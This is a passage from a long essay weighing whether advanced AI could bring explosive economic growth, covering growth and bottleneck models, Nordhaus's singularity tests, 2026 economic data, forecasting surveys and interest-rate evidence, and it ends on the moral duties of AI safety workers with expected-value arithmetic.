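Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) uses figures for the American economy that can go into this formula. Investment is 20% of output, 5% of machinery wears out each year, and the machinery is worth 2.5 times a year's output, so A is 0.4. The growth rate is then 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3%. Machines that replaced workers but were no more productive than today's would therefore keep growth going without speeding it up. For growth of 30% with the same investment, A would have to be 1.75, so a dollar of machinery would have to produce a dollar of output in about seven months.

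Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, examined whether AI workers could be cheap enough for explosive growth. They took an estimate that the human brain does about 10^15 calculations a second and assumed AI software could be as efficient. At the chip prices they used, computing for one AI worker would cost about $15,000. Output would then grow by more than 30% a year in any economy that saved at least 20% of its income, as many Western countries have done.

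If the brain does ten times as many calculations, the cost rises to $150,000, and explosive growth looks unlikely at that price. But the price of computing was halving roughly every two and a half years, and at that rate it would fall tenfold in a little over eight years. The estimate leaves out the cost of robot bodies, which a lot of work would need.

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that output could multiply many times without new inventions, because most people are far poorer than the richest residents of their own country and bringing everyone up to that standard would take far more production. They are replying to the objection that more workers with the same technology would only produce more of the same things, which they think has some merit.

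Growth accelerates once machines also do research, even though ideas get harder to find. The estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu use implies that doubling research spending eventually improves technology by only about 25%, but that is enough. If the whole economy doubles, twice the machines produce twice the output and the extra research makes everything 25% more productive, so output becomes 2.5 times as large. Each doubling therefore comes sooner than the last. This is Kremer's loop between people and ideas, with machines in place of people. It still works with some shortage of other inputs. If doubling the machines raised output by only 60%, the two effects together would still double it, since 1.6 × 1.25 is 2.

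Davidson argued in his 2021 report that AI able to replace labour could restart this loop. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively gave a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if people develop sufficiently advanced AI. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance at about even, given AI that can do most or all of the work in the economy, and consider any estimate below 20% unreasonably low. In one passage they give the same even odds to widespread automation and explosive growth both happening this century, which is consistent with their other estimate only if such automation is almost certain.

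Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model that anyone can run online under their own assumptions. Investment buys chips and better algorithms, which let AI do a growing share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Expanding quickly costs more. Each unit costs 1 + a × g/2 times the normal price, where g is the year's investment as a share of existing machinery and a is a number of years that the user chooses. With a set at four, investment equal to 5% of existing machinery raises the price by 10%, and investment equal to 50% doubles it.

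Epoch AI left AI's effect on general research out of its GATE model, partly because including it often leads to infinite output, which the model cannot handle. In models without that effect, growth usually levels off once AI does all the work, so GATE may understate how fast the economy could grow. Other simplifications push its growth estimates up. In GATE, a single planner invests for the benefit of the whole economy, which no real company does, and AI never runs short of training data.

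### What happens when some tasks still need people

Machines might take over most essential work but not all of it. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) models this case, with machines taking over more and more of the tasks involved in producing goods and ideas. According to Jones and Tonetti's summary, growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both, but bottlenecks may hold it back. Growth can stay limited even when automation is nearly complete.

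How much a bottleneck matters depends on the "elasticity of substitution", which measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. The elasticity is zero for left and right shoes, because an extra left shoe is useless by itself. At 1 or above, enough of one task can make up for any shortage of another.

With an elasticity of 0.5, output behaves like the average speed of a journey. Suppose a traveller walks ten equal stretches of road. If a machine instead carries her over five of them in no time, the journey takes half as long, so her average speed doubles. If the machine covers nine, her average speed rises tenfold but can go no higher, because she still has to walk the last stretch.

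In general, if people still do a share f of the tasks and machines do the rest infinitely fast, output rises by this factor, where σ is the elasticity:

gain = (1/f)^(σ/(1−σ))

The formula assumes that workers don't switch tasks. If everyone whose tasks were automated could move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, each of those tasks would have 1/f times as many workers, and the gain would be 1/f times larger. The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

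| Elasticity | Half automated, workers stay | Half automated, workers move | 90% automated, workers stay | 90% automated, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 16 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Both sides of the debate accept this arithmetic but choose different elasticities. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labour in the United States. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, the average in another review of the evidence. They also argue that estimates for capital and labour set an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks. When machines get cheaper, companies can use more of them on tasks that machines already do, and can also give them new tasks. The second response makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

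The history of computers supports a low value of σ. The share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other tasks, that share should have risen as computing got cheaper. Still, nobody has observed an economy in which machines do 90% of the work almost for free, so every estimate of σ comes from much smaller changes.

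The choice of elasticity matters a great deal. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. At an elasticity of 0.3, performing all of software's current tasks infinitely well would raise output by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at a third of the economy, and if AI did all of it infinitely well, output would rise by about 19%.

That 19% depends on holding everything else constant. Millions of office workers would presumably find something else to do, and if they were productive in the remaining jobs, output could rise by as much as 78%. These examples also leave out any new ideas the AI systems might have.

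A bottleneck limits the size of the gain, but the growth rate also depends on how long the gain takes. A tenfold rise in output averages 4.7% a year over fifty years, but 29% a year over nine. The gains also come late: at an elasticity of 0.5, if workers don't move to the remaining tasks, automating the first half of all tasks doubles output, and so does going from 90% to 95%. If companies automated tasks at a steady pace, growth might therefore look ordinary for decades and then become extremely fast.

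### Why the explosion could be slow

Charles Jones, who co-wrote the 2019 chapter, calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he argues that automating intelligence could well speed up growth, but that most of the gains will come only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links. People today have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than people had in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. Computers calculate almost instantly, but a person still has to decide what to calculate.

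Jones and Christopher Tonetti first looked at past automation. If American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, they calculate, total factor productivity would have grown 87% less by 2023. At any given task, machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people, so businesses gained by moving more tasks to machines. Jones and Tonetti estimated which tasks businesses had automated, and when, by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a measurement they call "heroic".

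They then simulated the future with a model in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Growth looks the same for about 75 years whether machines can eventually do every task or people must always do 3% of them. We could therefore learn very little from present growth rates about whether an explosion is coming.

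In a second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. A newer version in Jones's slides from May 2026 has growth of 13% by 2040. But the simulation in the March draft starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so actual growth would first have to rise to that level.

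Jones and the believers in explosive growth therefore disagree more about when growth will explode than about whether it will. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that growth will be at least 30% by 2040, because automation will come sooner than Jones allows for. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws on Jones to argue that even very rapid progress in AI will add little to total growth for years.

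*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of this divide to how seriously each side takes weak links. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026), a large forecasting study, similarly found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly AI will improve. Better AI models alone may therefore do little to settle the argument.

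Jones also warns that weak links could cause AI's harms to arrive before its benefits, since damage to one link can cause large losses. An AI with superhuman programming skills might add almost nothing to output while letting a criminal break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### Other limits on growth

Research may have to wait for physical experiments, so the bottleneck formula applies here too. If thinking and experiments each make up half of research and the elasticity is 0.5, infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace of discovery. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast is sensitive to this bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu partly reply that an economy could grow explosively for a while just by adding AI workers and machines, but they admit this would be significantly harder if AI could not speed up research.

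The same reply considers whether ideas might become harder to find than past data suggest. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is very unlikely to prevent explosive growth, though they concede there is little evidence about how productive research would be in an economy short of other inputs.

Energy and land are finite, but people use a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Towns, roads and other built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land, according to Erdil and Besiroglu. Even with no gains in efficiency, this leaves room for output to grow nearly a hundredfold. At 30% a year, that would take more than fifteen years.

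Even if the economy has room to expand, slow construction of power stations could prevent explosive growth long before sunlight ran out. Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, where growth reached 10% a year for long periods and about 15% at its peak. Explosive growth would require about 30% a year, twice China's peak, with AI helping to build. They consider this feasible, but no large economy has grown that fast.

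Governments could also slow AI down by restricting the training of large models or by requiring a person to make certain decisions in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold for decades, because the profits and military advantages of AI would be large and the cost of training a model keeps falling. Their main precedent is Britain, which tried to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took out people, machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. But this shows only how hard it is to keep a technology from foreigners, and it is much easier for a government to keep human judges in its own courts.

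People may also prefer that humans provide some services. Chess programs beat every human player, yet audiences still watch humans play. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that this preference applies to 5% to 10% of present tasks and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.7. Output could then grow more than a thousandfold if workers can move freely into those tasks. With much more pessimistic figures of 25% of tasks and an elasticity of one third, it could still grow eightfold.

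Erdil and Besiroglu use the same pessimistic figures to consider whether companies could trust AI systems to act without supervision. If not, people would have to keep making many decisions themselves, and human oversight would become one of the bottlenecks. They say this could quite plausibly prevent explosive growth. Yet in discussing human services, they call an eightfold gain enough for explosive growth if it comes within a decade. Growth would average 30% a year only if that gain came in just under eight years. They draw different conclusions from the same eightfold gain because they have no firm estimate of how long the change would take.

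Erdil and Besiroglu consider several objections and judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to block explosive growth. They still put the overall odds of explosive growth at only about even, because when there are several unlikely obstacles, it can be quite likely that at least one is real. They also expect the obstacles to be correlated, since most would be easier to overcome if very capable AI proves good at solving problems in general, and harder if it proves disappointing.

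### Britain's escape from land

Automation could let an economy grow without being limited by scarce labour, as England's economy earlier outgrew the limits set by scarce land. Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson (2025) used centuries of data on wages, population, capital and rents to estimate when and how growth began in England. Until about 1600, wages rose only when the population fell, because fewer people then shared the same land. Productivity improved over the next two centuries. After 1800, wages grew more in sixty years than they had in the previous two hundred.

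The evidence on rents suggests that land had become less important to England's economy. Population, wages and the capital stock all grew quickly after 1750. If the economy had still depended on land as much as before, competition for the same fields should have pushed rents up steeply, but rents stayed nearly flat.

Coal is the most likely explanation. Earlier economies got much of their energy from woodland and from animals that ate grass and oats, which all took up land, while a coal mine takes up very little. Coalfields also account for much of the growth of nearby European cities, but only after 1750. Farming raised output enormously thousands of years earlier without making land any less important, so a large gain in productivity does not always free people from the input that limits them.

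If AI made growth less dependent on labour, as coal made it less dependent on land, growth could take off. For that to happen, AI would have to do most of the economy's work, and the industries that supply AI would have to need few workers. If every data centre needed electricians, chip engineers and builders, the economy would still depend on labour indirectly. Nobody has carefully measured how much labour the whole supply chain uses, or whether the amount is falling. Labour's share of national income has fallen only modestly in the 2020s.

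Labour may also be harder to replace than land was. Landowners mostly supplied food, fuel and fibre, and coal alone took over much of the demand for fuel, whereas workers do thousands of different things. Britain also came to rely less on its own land by importing cotton and, later, most of its grain, but the world as a whole has nowhere to import workers from.

Britain never stopped needing land for food, but farmers learned to grow far more on each acre, so the need no longer held the economy back. The need for human labour might ease in the same way in some jobs. One electrician with good robots could perhaps do the work of fifty, but a dementia patient who wants human company through the night needs a person there the whole time.

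When land stopped limiting Britain's output, growth in output per person rose from around 0.1% a year to around 1%. It didn't reach 30%, partly because workers then became the scarce input. An economy that no longer needed many workers would probably run short of something else, such as electricity, minerals or building permits, and could grow only as fast as people and machines could supply it.

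## What current data and forecasts show

If AI were starting to replace labour across the economy, official statistics would eventually show it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2021) worked out what to look for. He tested the idea that improvements in computers and AI will at some point make growth speed up without limit, which he called the Singularity. In a draft, he set the threshold at growth of 20% a year. The cost of a standard calculation fell by about 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, and believers in the Singularity mostly cited such improvements in computing as evidence. Nordhaus replied that these improvements matter only in proportion to how much of the economy they reach.

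### Nordhaus's six tests

Growth accelerates in his model even though invention never speeds up. According to Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, a typical run holds the number of workers constant, makes capital 10% more effective every year and sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital at 1.25. When the elasticity is above 1, companies respond to cheaper machines by spending a larger part of their budgets on them, so capital's share of income rises. A standard rule of growth accounting shows why that matters:

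growth of output ≈ capital's share × growth of capital + labour's share × growth of labour

If capital earns 40% of income, a 10% yearly improvement in capital adds 4 percentage points to growth. If it earns 80%, the same improvement adds 8 points, and the richer economy can also afford more machines, which raises growth further.

The tests follow from this. The table is based on a summary in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*

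| What should happen as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital takes nearly all income | Its share was rising, but needed about 100 more years |
| Capital becomes very cheap | Outside computing, costs were falling slowly |
| The stock of capital grows relative to output | It was slowly shrinking |
| Computers and software dominate the capital stock | Their share was rising, but needed more than 100 years |
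| Wages grow faster and faster | Wage growth was slowing |

The last test is consistent with the second because, in the model, the economy grows so quickly that workers' pay rises steeply even as their share of the economy shrinks.

Nordhaus tentatively concluded that the Singularity was not near, and offered his tests as early warning signs. His data mostly stop around 2014. One participant in the forum discussion objected that the data cover a fairly short period and that the model relies on a lot of assumptions about what technological change would look like.

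### The American economy in late 2026

Productivity growth has not risen sharply. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. It is hard to say how much of that growth came from AI, because output per hour also rises when workers get more machinery of any kind or when companies stop hiring inexperienced people. The figure could also understate a real gain from AI, because the hours staff spend learning to use it have not yet led to extra output.

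Statisticians might also fail to count improvements in AI. Nordhaus tested this possibility for computers. If an accountancy firm's software improves by more than the statistics record, the firm still completes more accounts with the same measured inputs, so the missing gain appears as higher productivity in accounting. He looked for a broad rise of this kind outside the technology industries and found none. This test would miss AI that people use at home for free, since no business sells the result.

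Total output has grown faster. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Axios reported the government's revised estimate of November 25 and attributed the upward revision to AI investment and consumer spending. The 4.3% is an annual rate, so the economy grew by about 1.1% in three months. Investment counts towards GDP as soon as it happens, so building a data centre raises GDP even if nobody ever finds a profitable use for it.

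Workers' share of income is the figure that best fits a coming singularity, because companies that replaced workers with AI would reduce it. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times article *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). This puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

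Several things besides automation would also lower workers' share. The remaining 50.4% includes profit, some taxes, the earnings of the self-employed and the depreciation of buildings and equipment. Depreciation rises when companies buy chips that last only a few years. High profits at a few dominant firms could also lower workers' share.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to figures Fortune published in October, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. The 2026 figure equals roughly 2.4% of American output, though some of the money goes abroad. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future commitments by these four companies and Oracle, The Next Web reported. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

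So information capital is growing quickly, as Nordhaus's fifth test requires. His model also requires it to earn a growing share of income. Spending alone can't show that, because companies may be building either because customers will pay or because they fear falling behind their rivals. Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses bring in. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, the share of American business income that goes to computers had fallen since 2000, so that decline would first have to reverse.

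In late 2026, the capital tests point weakly towards a singularity and the productivity test points away from it, much as they did in Nordhaus's data. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that AI's effects on the labour market have been fairly muted while its use has grown rapidly, so either the effects will stay small or the economy is at the very beginning of a much larger change. The paper's three modelled scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so today's figures could fit any of them.

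### Proofs, experiments and software

AI's abilities have improved much faster than the economy has grown. On November 20, 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. In October, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard questions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described that result and several others in *The Mathocalypse*.

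Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a proof needs no patients, factories or permits, and a computer can check it. These results are strong evidence that AI can do very difficult mental work, but weak evidence about economic growth, since even a famous theorem may not affect output for decades.

AI research matters more for growth, because it could speed up AI itself. In *TasteVal*, from October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran them. The model used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

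This result is relevant to the objection that research has to wait for experiments, because a researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them. But these experiments ran on computers, and better choices would save less time in a drug trial.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan described their study in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Bottlenecks in the rest of the work could account for the gap between coding and releases. If coding made up 36% of the work behind a release, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast while everything else stayed the same, releases would rise by 30%. Even infinitely fast coding would raise them by only 56%. The 36% is an assumption chosen to fit the two findings, and some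 of the extra activity may be code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a July 2026 study by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at one firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. However, developers told to double their output can split their work into smaller changes, and the firm may keep a change that is useful to no one.

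Narayanan and Kapoor would expect such a gap, because they think organisations adapt slowly. Someone who expects fast growth could reply that 30% more releases is already a large effect, and that AI may soon take over testing and planning too. The two studies can't settle this, because people still do the testing and planning at the companies they describe.

### The interest-rate test

Statistics describe the past, whereas long-term interest rates depend on what people expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this to ask whether investors believe in transformative AI. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have little reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have less. In both cases, borrowers have to offer more to attract lenders. Economists often write the relationship like this:

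real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + θ × growth of consumption

The real interest rate is the interest rate after inflation, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1, impatience is 1% and growth is 2%, the real rate is 3%. If people expected growth of 30% instead, the rate would be 31%. A 10% yearly risk of extinction would add about ten percentage points.

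In January 2023, Chow and colleagues argued that low real interest rates at horizons of 30 to 50 years meant either that transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or that markets were radically underestimating how soon it would come. Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds then paid roughly 1.5% a year above inflation, and in 2025 they paid around 2.5%. Government deficits could explain this noticeable rise without AI, and 2.5% is still far below the rate that the formula gives for explosive growth.

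The test is much weaker against the view that explosive growth is merely possible. If a bond makes a single payment in thirty years, that payment will be worth almost nothing to its owner if growth explodes well before then, and there will be no owner if humanity dies out. A 10% chance of either outcome lowers the bond's price by about 10%, which raises its yearly yield over the thirty years by only 0.35 percentage points. A 50% chance raises it by 2.3 points. Low rates are good evidence that investors do not confidently expect a transformation, but they don't show whether investors see a 10% chance or none.

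Critics also question the theory that expecting advanced AI raises interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. For example, someone who expected AI to produce a treatment for ageing in 2045 might save hard to afford it, which would push rates down. People who fear extinction may also keep saving. Their savings will matter only if they survive, so they might as well plan for that case.

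*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gives another reason to expect high interest rates. Households in the model compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, because their wealth will determine how much AI labour they control. One-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. Actual rates in rich countries are far below 10%, so either few people expect this competition or few plan for it as carefully as the households in the model.

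Markets could also be wrong. Traders usually correct a mispriced bond because they can profit from it, but a bet on AI in 2045 might lose money for years first, and a trader who correctly predicted extinction would never collect the profit.

### What economists and forecasters expect

The results of forecasting surveys depend heavily on who takes part and what they are asked. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Participants forecast growth first in general, and then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030.

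In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. AI researchers do years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. Respondents were told that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that laws or social habits might delay its use. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. The table shows the median forecasts of yearly American growth.

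| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even the AI experts' highest figure is far from explosive growth. The economists were very unsure about the rapid scenario, with a median range of 1% to 7% for the late 2040s. Karger and colleagues report that, in their written reasons, some cited slow diffusion, the years it takes to build power plants, and the fact that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Some also thought that war, social collapse or many people leaving the workforce could reduce output.

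The 3.5% is hard to reconcile with the bottleneck model. If 90% of tasks were automated over twenty years, output would grow by about 12% a year at an elasticity of 0.5, and by about 5% at Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, even if displaced workers found no other work. The median economist must therefore expect companies to use much less AI than they could, or expect something else to hold growth back.

This survey has weaknesses. Only about 3% of the experts invited completed it, perhaps because it took eight hours on average. The final sample included only two economists from the group of well-known names. Respondents also had to choose among three scenarios and could not answer that none fitted. They finished the survey months before the proofs of autumn 2026, but new evidence of AI's abilities might not have changed their growth forecasts much. Differences between the scenarios accounted for only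 5.2% of the variance, according to a thread quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes another survey, the one that comes closest to comparing AI with farming. Its panel forecast AI's impact by 2040 on the "Technological Richter Scale", which the statistician Nate Silver devised. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 compares with the rise of humans. In April and May 2026, the experts on average gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 24% and level 10 11%. Levels 9 and 10 together give a 35% chance that AI will be at least as important as agriculture by 2040. The superforecasters' total for those two levels is 31.5%.

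Among people who had also answered in the summer of 2025, the average forecast level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The scale measures impact on society in general, so a forecaster can give AI a 9 and still expect modest GDP growth. This may be why the panel's forecasts look so much bolder than the economists'.

The same panel expected artificial general intelligence much later than many AI companies do. In the question, this meant AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree such AI existed before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050.

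The panel may have been too cautious about the near future. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take people up to 3.4 hours with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

Expectations for the next few years remain modest outside the industry. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* reported in October 2026 that about 80% of each group the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like that of 2026. Platformer reported that when the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists in June 2026 how AI would affect the number of jobs, half expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains.

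### Anthropic's staff and the public

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked Anthropic's staff and American adults similar questions. Ninety-one per cent of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

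The two groups also have different experiences of AI. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's employees do a lot of programming, where AI is strongest, and they chose to work at a company founded on the belief that AI will be momentous. For both reasons, their answers are a poor guide to how much time AI would save a nurse or a shop manager.

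The researchers then fed the answers into an economic model. The Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) reports that the median answers implied American growth in 2030 of 17.1% for the 1,334 staff and 5.4% for the 10,980 adults from the public. The public's figure is strange, because members of the public surveyed by Karger and colleagues predicted growth of only 2.4% over the years to 2030. The samples and periods differ, and so do the questions. Karger's respondents forecast growth themselves, whereas Anthropic's answered questions about tasks, and the researchers used the model to calculate growth from those answers. Most people have probably never worked out what their beliefs about AI imply for GDP, and the model may omit obstacles that they have in mind.

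The same difference affects what each study can show about disagreement. Karger and colleagues found that people disagree mostly about AI's economic effects. Anthropic's calculation applies the same model to everyone's answers, so the gap in growth can come only from differences in those answers.

### What would separate the views by 2031

The model behind these figures gives some of the clearest predictions to check. Korinek and colleagues use it for three scenarios, without assigning them probabilities. GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI under modest change, 8.3% higher under substantial change and 32% higher under extreme change. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) gives the dollar totals as about $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion and $44.4 trillion, against $33.6 trillion without AI. The model leaves out rapid advances in robotics and most of the ways automated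 research could speed up further automation, so growth could exceed even the extreme scenario.

The table lists what we would expect over the next five years under each view. The figures in the last column for labour's share and unemployment come from the extreme scenario, and the other thresholds are rough.

| Measure | If AI is large but ordinary | If explosive growth is approaching |
|---|---|---|
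| Growth in output per hour, averaged over three years | Up to about 3% | Above 5% and still rising |
| Labour's share of income, about 60% on the broad measure | Falls by half a point a year or less | Falls to about 45% |
| Unemployment among office and professional workers | Changes little | Reaches nearly one in five |
| Software releases and downloads | Keep lagging far behind coding | Catch up with coding |
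| Computing's share of business income | Stays near 3% | Rises for several years |
| Real interest rates over thirty years | Stay below about 4% | Rise by several points |

Several of these indicators would have to change together to be good evidence, since each has other possible causes. A recession would raise unemployment among office workers, and a debt crisis would raise interest rates. Productivity growth above 5% would be the hardest to attribute to something else, especially in industries that do not build or supply data centres. More famous proofs would add little evidence, because both sides already expect AI to get better at mathematics. Another record year of investment would show only that companies still expect a return.

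If none of this had happened by the end of 2031, the median views of Anthropic's staff would have been badly wrong, and Moll and Imas's expectation of 4% to 5% growth would look less plausible. Jones and Tonetti could still be right that growth will explode eventually, because growth in their simulations looks ordinary for decades first. The measures would also be weak evidence about loss of control, which could happen while productivity grew at 2% a year. People who test AI models are the most likely to notice that danger.

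## Whether greater stakes create greater duties

Many people who test AI models believe that AI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and some conclude that they have duties other engineers don't have. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. There is a serious chance that advanced AI will do grave harm.
2. What people do now can still change the outcome.
3. AI safety workers are among the people who can change it.
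4. People who can prevent grave harm at a reasonable cost to themselves ought to do so.

None of the four mentions the size of the change. A vast change could be harmless or beyond anyone's control, but an AI model that helped someone build a pandemic virus could kill millions of people without changing long-run growth.

People can come to feel responsible for a risk that once seemed distant when their own work might affect it. In *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?*, the technologist Matuschak (2023) writes that he had long thought of AI risk as "someone else's problem", much like nuclear non-proliferation. Then he began to have ideas for products that used large language models, and wondered whether building them, or even talking about them in public, would increase the danger. If so, he thought, he might more or less have to give up his career.

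MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves argue that when the stakes are very high, a person ought to choose an option close to the best one, provided that it breaks no serious moral rule and requires comparatively little sacrifice. In *The moral case for long-term thinking* (2021), they and Thornley conclude that "we are morally required" to take up work such as guiding the development of AI.

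That "we" includes everyone. A senator or a billionaire may have far more influence over AI than a junior evaluator, so this argument would give them a heavier duty. High stakes might create duties, but they don't explain why AI safety workers in particular should have them.

### Eight thousand lives

To compare a small chance of preventing a disaster with a certain good, people often calculate expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a researcher's career lowers by one in a million the chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive:

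8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 lives

Hardly any doctor saves so many. But safety research can backfire. It might make a dangerous model easier to sell, or convince officials that a problem is under control when it isn't. Suppose there is a 45% chance that the researcher's work raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise have lowered it:

0.55 × 8,000 − 0.45 × 8,000 = 800 lives

Suppose a safety researcher's career would save 8,000 lives if it went well and lose 8,000 if it backfired. With a 45% chance of backfiring, the expected benefit is 800 lives, a tenth of what it would be with no such risk. At 50% the expected benefit is zero, and at 55% the expected result is 800 lives lost. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within five percentage points. Higher stakes don't solve this problem, because they multiply the harm as well as the benefit. Even at 45%, if someone else would have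 taken the job and done it 90% as well, the researcher's counterfactual impact falls from 800 lives to 80.

The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill estimated the effect of spending rather than of careers. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1% or more, which they considered highly conservative, and guessed that carefully spending $1 billion would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. They acknowledged that they had no hard data for this.

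Together, the two figures give a reduction in risk of one in 100,000. If we count only people alive today, that saves 80,000 lives at $12,500 each. Greaves and MacAskill estimated that malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, so on these cautious figures AI safety is a good cause but not the best one. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, the median in two surveys they cite, the cost falls to $250 a life.

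Counting future generations makes the stakes much larger. Greaves and MacAskill expect at least 10^24 future beings, and on that estimate every $100 spent on AI safety does as much good as saving a trillion lives.

### Thorstad's objections to the arithmetic

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks such figures are far too high. In *High risk, low reward*, he grants that future lives count and that people should base decisions on expected value. He begins with a simple model in which each century of human life is worth *v* and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century. He then supposes that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*.

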